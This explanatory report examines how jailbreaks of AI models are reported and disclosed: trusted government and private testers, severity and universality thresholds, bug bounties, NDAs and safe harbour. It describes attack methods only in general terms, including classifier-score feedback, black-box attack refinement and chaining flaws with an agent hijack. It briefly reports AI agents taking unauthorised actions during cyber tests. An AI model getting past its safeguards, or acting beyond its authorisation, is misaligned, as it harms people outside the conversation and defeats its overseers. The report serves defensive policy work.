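# Responsible disclosure of AI jailbreaks: trusted testers, severity ratings and time to fix

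## What is a jailbreak, and how does reporting one differ from reporting a software flaw?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that keep it from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies look for jailbreaks themselves, but outsiders also find many: government institutes, contracted testers, business partners, academics and hobbyists. Responsible disclosure means that an outsider who finds a jailbreak tells the company before telling anyone who might misuse it.

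The phrase "responsible disclosure" comes from software security, where researchers and manufacturers argued for years over who should learn of a flaw, and when. AI companies have adopted much of that field's vocabulary and some of its practices. People disagree about whether a jailbreak is enough like a software flaw for those practices to work. The answer affects how fast a company can repair its model and how long someone who finds a jailbreak should stay quiet about it.

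### Layers of safeguards

Developers stack several safeguards on a model because none of them is reliable alone. The AI company Anthropic uses four on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Access controls limit who may use a model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Finally, Anthropic monitors past use for patterns of misuse, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to do so, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

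The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on which of these layers the attacker has beaten. An attacker who gets the model to answer instead of refusing has defeated only the safety training, and a classifier may still cut off the answer. One who also gets past the classifier will obtain the dangerous answer, but monitoring may then expose the account and let the developer shut it down. Only an attacker who gets past every layer can continue without being stopped.

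People disagree about where in this sequence the word "jailbreak" begins to apply. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that coaxing a model to continue after it has refused is an old weakness of nearly all language models, and that its strongest protections are in separate classifiers, which such coaxing does not affect. The company added that the genuine answers contained only general information from public sources and that some of the others had not come from Fable 5.

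Anthropic was judging its own product. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft defines a jailbreak more broadly, as a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail. By that definition, Pliny's method was a jailbreak of one layer, if it worked as claimed. Whether or not a method counts as a jailbreak, the developer needs to learn from the report which layers failed and what the system produced.

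A jailbreak can get past a classifier without producing anything dangerous. Defenders and attackers both search code for weaknesses, so many of their requests look alike, and a classifier that allowed every doubtful request would miss real attacks. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak as minor if the only blocked requests it gets through are in that margin.

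Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Suppose a bookseller trains its chatbot never to give away the endings of detective novels. A wording that gets the chatbot to name the murderer in only one novel is a narrow jailbreak, meaning it works on one or a few forbidden requests. If the same wording gets it to give away the ending of almost any novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

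Organizations differ on how widely a jailbreak must work to count as universal. For Anthropic, a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities is enough. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term for a piece of added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. A company's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which threshold the company applied.

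### How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

For a long time, a person who found a flaw in a piece of software had two poor options. The first was to tell the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. The vendor might do nothing, because a repair would cost money and admitting the flaw could hurt its reputation, and customers would go on using a product that somebody already knew how to break. The second was to publish everything, which forced the vendor to act but also showed attackers who read it how to exploit the flaw before the repair was ready.

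In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first and publishes later, on agreed terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe this practice as a compromise that researchers and vendors reached after a long struggle. The embargo is the period before publication when everyone involved keeps the finding from the public so that the vendor can fix the flaw.

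The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, did much of the brokering. Since 1988 it has received reports of flaws, arranged repairs among the affected vendors and published advisories after the repairs were released. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes it as the oldest software vulnerability coordinator in the world. A coordinator is a third party that helps the finder and vendor work together. It is most useful when a flaw affects many vendors, when the vendor does not respond, or when the finder and vendor are in dispute.

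If the public learns of a flaw before anyone can say what to do about it, attackers gain and users do not. But secrecy protects users only for a limited time. As CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* puts it, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." Leaks also become more likely as an embargo lengthens and more people learn the secret. The compromise therefore gives the vendor time to prepare a repair, and in return the vendor gives up the power to suppress the finding.

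*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes coordinated disclosure at length, and the practice is now official advice. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the National Security Agency and several foreign partners. There is agreement on the principle, but CERT/CC still reports strong disagreement among security people about the proper way to disclose.

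A case from November 2026 shows how quickly fixes for a software flaw can be released. The research firm Calif had found a serious flaw in Java, a programming platform that runs on many servers. News of the flaw leaked early, and on 17 November Calif announced that it was going public ahead of schedule. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the maintainers released fixes that afternoon, and Calif's full write-up followed. It was the firm's second leaked embargo in two months.

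### What changes with an AI model

The Java flaw was an arithmetic mistake. When given a certain malformed input, the program miscalculated a length and wrote 64 bytes of data where at most two belonged. Engineers can find and correct such a mistake without taking anything away from honest users.

As CNAS explains, a model learns from its training data an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and no approximation is right everywhere. A jailbreak therefore can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The usual repair is to retrain a classifier to recognise the reported technique. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

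The 99% figure measures success only against the specific technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker whose prompt has stopped working will try another wording. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Developers may also change a classifier after training it. Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless questions.

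In one respect AI companies have it easier. A Java fix protects nobody until the people who run Java install it, and Hackaday points out that they must replace it everywhere it lives. CERT/CC calls these people deployers. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers is vendor and deployer at once, so a new classifier can protect all its users on the day the company switches it on. (The advantage disappears with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot reach the copies.)

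Several companies can also have the same weakness. In software, this can happen because many products contain the same borrowed component, and a coordinator can make sure everyone replaces it. A jailbreak technique may work on different companies' models even if they share no component that anyone could replace, so each company must find its own repair. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme for jailbreaks, accordingly gives more weight to a technique that defeats several companies' models than to one that defeats several models from a single company.

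FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. They found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A working jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,000. If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another, so a report that reaches only one company may do little to protect the public.

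The harm from a jailbreak is also harder to assess. It depends on what the model can do without its safeguards and how much of that help the attacker could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that uncovered Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been very serious, but the same output today would give an attacker nothing because every scanner already detects the flaw. A severity rating can therefore go out of date even if the jailbreak hasn't changed, and a technique that was harmless on a weak model may be worth reassessing when it works on a stronger one.

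The two fields differ most in publication. A software advisory can warn users without teaching attackers much, and CERT/CC notes that some advisories name only a general weakness while others include a working demonstration. Calif published its account of the Java flaw but held back its attacks on particular applications, and each target needs its own setup. A jailbreak, by contrast, is often just text that anyone can copy and paste, which is presumably why CNAS treats openly publishing a finished prompt as worse than openly publishing a technique.

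Public reports of software flaws also help attackers, who build exploits from them and from the patches themselves, so the difference is one of degree. But a jailbreak report stays useful to attackers for longer. Installing a patch removes the software flaw from a user's machine, whereas attackers can still use a published jailbreak as a starting point for rewording after the developer has blocked it.

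### Whether the software norms carry over

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that they do. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that finders lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. They want an independent body that would do for AI what CERT/CC does for software by taking in reports, alerting every affected company under a limited embargo and helping the finder publish afterwards. They warn that without proper channels, some finders will post their results on social media and others may sell them. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers, so both speak from experience but also have a personal interest in how companies treat people like them.

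Google, by contrast, has excluded jailbreaks from its rules for paying outside researchers since 2023, and continued to do so when it opened a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that such a programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Google's reason, which is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". On this view, a jailbreak report gives researchers a useful example of an ongoing problem, but an engineer can't fix that problem and close the report. Consistent with this, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* proposes grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and help develop objective ways of assessing them.

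Google (2023) describes a jailbreak as something a user does "in your own session", and lists it beside factual errors. The flaws Google does pay for are mostly those that let an attacker harm someone else, for instance by changing a victim's account. This distinction made sense when the worst a jailbreak could produce was an offensive paragraph that only the user would see, but it makes much less sense for a model that can help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, because those harm people outside the conversation.

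On the long-term effort, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. FAR.AI's results give them some support, since two companies had already blocked attacks that still worked on the other two, including Google. This support is limited because FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic and its standard as a minimum. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a later tracker from the safety company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

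Google is probably right that nobody will soon rid AI models of jailbreaks as a class, but software vendors still accept reports of individual flaws even though nobody has rid software of flaws either. The objection applies more strongly to publishing jailbreaks than to reporting them. Even after a fix, Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves would let finders describe their work only at a high level, and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Calif, by contrast, could explain the Java flaw in byte-level detail once the fix was out.

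## Who are the trusted testers, and what are they given?

A trusted tester is an outside body that a developer lets test a model or its safeguards under agreed terms, often before release. Trusted testers include government institutes, specialist testing organisations and business partners. By choosing them in advance, a developer can avoid part of the dispute over publication. If a tester will keep information confidential, the developer can also share material it would never show other outsiders, such as the design of its classifiers or a version of the model that refuses no requests.

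### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most advanced models for their governments. Britain set up AISI in 2023, and it is the best-funded agency of its kind, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. CAISI is a division of the US Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In autumn 2026 CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The developers' accounts of its work predate the change and use the old name.

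Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with the companies. CAISI's predecessor reached the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, under President Biden. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said at the time that the American institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies and work closely with its British counterpart. The UK AI Security Institute says its testing is meant to show governments the risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

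### Testing organisations and partner companies

Developers also use private testers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, alongside the two government institutes. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the leaderboard of jailbreaks, also tests models for their developers. Gray Swan, a safety company, writes its own tests and runs public contests in which anyone may attack a set of models without knowing which is which. Entrants see only the models' replies. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company has paid them more than $1 million in prizes.

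Partner companies take part through a separate programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic uses it to give selected organisations its Mythos models, mainly so that they can defend software. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) groups Glasswing with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as programmes that help trusted security staff find and repair software flaws faster. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

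Glasswing partners are mainly users and only secondarily testers of safeguards, but they are well placed to test because they can compare what a jailbreak gets out of Fable 5 with what Mythos 5, a version of the same model, does when simply asked. Researchers at one partner, Amazon, reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic says it wants its own staff and its safety partners to find major jailbreaks before malicious actors do.

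The largest partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have mixed interests because they sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services and also develop competing models. They might benefit if Anthropic were embarrassed, or they might lose sales, so their motives are harder to judge than those of a government institute or a paid contractor.

### The course of a pre-release test

AISI receives models before deployment under agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The terms of testing can be hard for outsiders to see. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according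 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies also worry about confidentiality. In his June testimony to Congress, Meserole asked for clearer rules on when the government might have to disclose sensitive information that a company had volunteered.

The best public descriptions of what happens next are two posts that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 12 September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* covers tests of its classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* covers AISI's attacks on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and CAISI's attacks on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user.

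The developer has to choose which version of a system to give testers. Anthropic supplied several, from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy version and then refine it against harder ones. It also supplied prototype safeguards that it had not yet deployed to customers. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, learned how the system was built, and attacked the product after its release.

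Both companies told the testers a lot about their defences. Anthropic gave them the architecture of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content policy, including specific forbidden requests. It says testers would have been "searching blindly" without this information. OpenAI shared its internal policy on biological misuse and let AISI read its monitors' chain of thought, the reasoning these models write out while deciding whether a conversation is dangerous.

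AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. Frequent contact lets engineers clear up a misunderstanding before it wastes a week of testing. OpenAI also used it to build new test configurations based on what AISI had already found.

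AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again, in repeated rounds. It matters that the original tester retests a fix, because the developer may check only the reported attack, while the tester is likely to know similar ones.

In June 2026, as part of the settlement that brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised the US government that it would continue much of this practice. It will give designated agencies early access to models, and their safeguards, when the models materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and it will assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. When it builds new safeguards in response to a significant jailbreak, it will also share them for independent testing. CAISI had just tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards in this way.

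### What each level of access can establish

A tester with black-box access sees only what a customer sees, which is the answer or refusal to each request. If the tester finds a jailbreak this way, nobody can object that it depended on inside information. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the tester may not be able to tell which safeguard stopped the request or how close the request came to getting through.

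Both companies supplied "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards. Testers can use them to assess how dangerous the model would be if every protection failed. They can also give the same request to the protected and unprotected versions and compare the answers. If the jailbroken protected version gives a much vaguer answer, the jailbreak helps an attacker less than it first seemed to. But testing the unprotected version alone doesn't show whether an outsider could get past the safeguards.

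Anthropic also let government testers see classifier scores, the numbers behind each decision to block or allow. A tester with the scores can tell which failed attempts came close, and so improve an attack much faster. This makes the tester's success less representative of ordinary misuse. OpenAI says that in tests of its own systems, AISI found some safeguard failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble reaching without the same access and expertise. Such access also makes an unsuccessful search stronger evidence of security, because if skilled testers who have read the design documents find nothing, an outsider who has not read them will probably find nothing with similar methods and time.

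That reassurance weakened in February 2026, when AISI developed a method for refining attacks using only a model's responses. CNAS describes it as the strongest jailbreaking approach at the time. Outsiders had found closed models difficult to attack partly because they could not see inside them. If they can now get useful feedback from responses alone, a developer has less reason to dismiss a finding on the grounds that the tester had privileged access.

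OpenAI also disabled account bans for AISI. OpenAI reports that by the end of rapid testing, AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger, and that finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker and eventually led to a ban. The inference is reasonable, but the test could not confirm it because bans were disabled. The warnings showed that the system detected the attacks, but not how quickly a ban would have followed or whether the attacker could have carried on from another account.

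CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported the product as safer than it was. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. They endangered the user and were not jailbreaks in the usual sense, but testing for jailbreaks requires the same persistence.

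### What 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak can show

Anthropic published the best-known negative result, from tests of its classifiers, in January 2026. According to CNAS, testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. CNAS considers the result a first, and evidence that strong defences can make attacks much harder.

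If testers of this kind find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is *e* to the power of −1,700*r*. This falls to 5% when 1,700*r* is about 3, or when *r* is about one per 570 hours. By the usual statistical standard, the result therefore rules out higher rates but is compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 570 hours of work. Ten people working forty-hour weeks would reach 570 hours in about a week and a half.

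The same calculation on attempts gives a more favorable but less reliable figure, an upper limit of one success in 66,000. The totals work out at nearly two attempts a minute, so many attempts must have been small variations on one another rather than independent trials. The hourly calculation has a similar weakness, because testers learn as they go and later hours may be more productive than early ones. It also assumes that attackers resemble the testers in skill and access.

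A short test can fail to break even a fairly weak safeguard. On Gray Swan's benchmark for chemical weapons, jailbreak attacks get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, a tester who stopped after ten would find nothing 87% of the time, while one who made fifty would have about an even chance of at least one success. Most of these breaks are much less serious than a universal jailbreak, but finding either kind depends on effort in the same way.

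A null result also becomes less informative over time, because it applies to particular classifiers and to the attacks known when it was obtained. AISI's new method appeared only a month after Anthropic published. In April, according to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 is another company's model, so this does not contradict Anthropic's result, but it is a reason not to assume that a reassuring number from one model, or one group of testers, will hold for the next.

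The 1,700 hours do support the claim that finding a universal jailbreak in that system, with the methods of the time, was probably beyond a casual user and might have taken a competent team weeks. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know how the testers worked. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation should disclose: the system tested, the tools available to it, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. A count of hours covers only part of the methods and resources.

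### How independent the testers are

Developers have two reasons to use chosen testers. First, publishing classifier designs and known weaknesses for everyone would help attackers. Second, skilled testers are scarce. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and about three quarters of the participants never broke a model. The government testers, by contrast, gave Anthropic a universal jailbreak so serious that it restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic considers both groups useful, because open bounty programmes bring in many varied reports and expert teams find subtler problems.

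These are good reasons to use selected testers to find jailbreaks for the developer to fix, but weaker reasons for the public to accept those testers' assurance that a model is safe, because the developer decides what the testers may see and can stop inviting them.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Ticong (2026) describes the two events together in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* and observes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

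The order of events does not establish that Anthropic was punishing AISI. AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, which suggests a wider restriction. But AISI was able to test Mythos 5 when that model was also restricted to selected US organisations, and NDTV Profit, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The British government replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

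Governments can also block testers' access. Later in September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities judged them secure. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would again test leading models before release, and it was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was cautious about how long this would last, saying that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

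Who pays the testers is a separate problem. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so they don't need developers as clients, although Anthropic has promised the US government a significant allocation of computing power for testing and research. Private testers may need the companies' business. Six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor.

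Gray Swan responds that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Its record gives this some support. iAfrica reports that the company developed twelve new benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, yet its tracker showed an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. Testers compromised the model within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time. A tester protecting a partner would be unlikely to publish that result, though one unflattering result does not prove independence.

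The right to publish may matter most, but neither company's 2025 account sets out who decides what a tester may make public. When the companies released those accounts, AISI and NIST (2025) both directed readers to the companies' posts for the details. AISI's report on Mythos 5 shows that it can publish findings a developer would not like. CAISI is in a worse position. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

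Developers say they want stronger government testers. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should strengthen CAISI to do it. For now, the public often has to rely on the company being tested to report the tester's verdict. For example, after CAISI retested Fable 5, Anthropic announced that the centre considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

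## How can everyone else report a jailbreak, and what may they say about it?

People who are not trusted testers have to use whatever route the developer offers to outsiders. As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pay for certain jailbreaks, but only if the finder has applied, been accepted and signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep specified information secret. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer much less.

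### The routes at each developer

In August 2024 Anthropic invited experienced security researchers to apply for rewards of up to $15,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The company had already signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws.

Anthropic's current bug bounty, set out in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological threats past the company's classifiers. People can apply at any time, and those accepted receive a set of harmful biological questions to work on and free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic grades the results at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric.

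Participants may tell the public that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. They must also keep information about the test questions, the classifiers, the models and the other participants confidential. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

Anthropic set very different terms for the cyber jailbreak programme it opened in summer 2026, after the US government's action against Fable 5. It runs the programme on HackerOne, which handles flaw reports for many companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. The programme covers only Fable 5, and Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. Anthropic also promised that a team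 would watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Someone who has a biological jailbreak but no place in the bounty can still report it to Anthropic by email. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its general bug bounty excludes jailbreaks from rewards, but the company asks finders to email them in enough detail for its staff to replicate. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) includes the same request but gives a different address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that email comes with few assurances, though they go further and write that people outside the bounties have nowhere to disclose such a jailbreak safely.

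OpenAI used to accept applications only in short windows. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) gave applicants three weeks to apply and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and accepted applications for two months, but it covered the model only inside Codex Desktop, a coding product, so jailbreaks of the same model in ChatGPT were out of scope.

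In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. The continuing programme partly meets Barton-Cooper and Gleave's call for programmes that run all year and cover more kinds of harm.

OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty, open to the public since March 2026, mainly covers problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps" (OpenAI, 2026). Few jailbreaks are likely to qualify, because the usual fix is to retrain a classifier.

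Rewards for software flaws can be much larger. OpenAI raised its top payout for these flaws to $172,000 in November, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak, but only an exceptional finding that qualified for every bonus could earn it. The ordinary base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT is at most $30,000.

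Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who give the best available description of the other three developers' policies, say that all three exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google refers people to feedback tools inside its products. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no assurance of a reply. SpaceXAI directs people who find jailbreaks to a safety email address.

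| Developer and route | Who can use it | Jailbreaks covered | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants, under NDA | Universal, biological | $35,000 | No jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber, in Fable 5 | None | The finding, once timing is agreed |
| Anthropic, email | Anyone | Any | None stated | No NDA, but no clear rule |
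| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants, under NDA | Universal, biological | $50,000 | No prompts, answers or findings |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Case-by-case exceptions only | Case by case | No specific rule for jailbreaks in the announcement |
| Google, feedback tools | Any user | Single answers, not methods | None | No known terms |
| Meta | No known route | Excluded, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | None | No known terms |
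| SpaceXAI, email | Anyone | "Model issues" | None stated | No known terms |

The entry for Meta is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades AI companies, credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risk factors. The entry and the index could both be right if Meta pays for some dangerous flaws but not for jailbreaks. Anyone planning to test Meta's models should check its current rules first.

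The institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite these grades in their case against current reporting routes, but the grades are a poor guide to how a company treats an outside report. Bug bounties are only one of the six indicators behind each grade, and the others include tests of dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. Google DeepMind got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that pay for jailbreaks. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Anthropic opened its cyber programme.

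### One report to xAI

Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's email address in October 2025 and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

This is one finder's account of one report, without xAI's side. Someone at the company may have read the email, and engineers may even have blocked the technique without telling him, but he had no way to find out. A finder who doesn't know whether a jailbreak still works can't judge whether it is safe to discuss or whether to try harder to reach the company.

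Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's own record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Nothing in the account connects this fear to xAI's handling of this report. Lack of staff is a simpler explanation. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

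### What an NDA prevents a finder from doing

Suppose a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty finds a universal jailbreak that also works on Google's Gemini. Anthropic's published terms bar the participant from disclosing it "outside of the Program without express consent". On a plain reading, warning Google without permission would break the agreement.

Elsewhere, in its disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages this kind of warning. It asks finders to report a flaw separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. A bounty participant could argue that this promise applies to them too, but the policy is about software flaws, and relying on it over a signed contract would be risky. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous. They quote OpenAI's terms as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications",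 which gives a finder no more freedom to warn other companies.

Neither company's published terms include an exception for governments. A participant who wanted to alert AISI or CAISI would therefore have to ask the developer first, or get legal advice on whether national law overrides the contract. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. That may get the information to the right officials, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and the pledge does not mention other governments.

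In May 2026, amid pressure from lawmakers and others, Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality terms of another programme, Project Glasswing, whose partners use its Mythos models to find flaws in software. According to Quartz (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer had told the company that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Techzine reports that partners may now share their findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the media. Anthropic said the partners had asked for the original secrecy because they feared becoming targets.

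The Glasswing terms concern flaws in other people's software, and the owners can't repair those flaws until they know about them. A company whose model has the same weakness as Anthropic's needs a warning for the same reason.

### The legal risk and the limits of safe harbour

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing for jailbreaks violates developers' usage policies, because the tester has to ask a model for things its developer forbids. The developer could close the tester's account and might also have grounds to sue. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no case of a developer suing a jailbreaker, but the possibility alone may deter a student or an employee whose institution has cautious lawyers.

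Safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. In both its disclosure policy and its general bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but it makes no promise about bans. Researchers must exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists, stay out of other people's accounts and data, and obey the law. They may not demand payment as a condition of disclosure or threaten to publish irresponsibly. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith.

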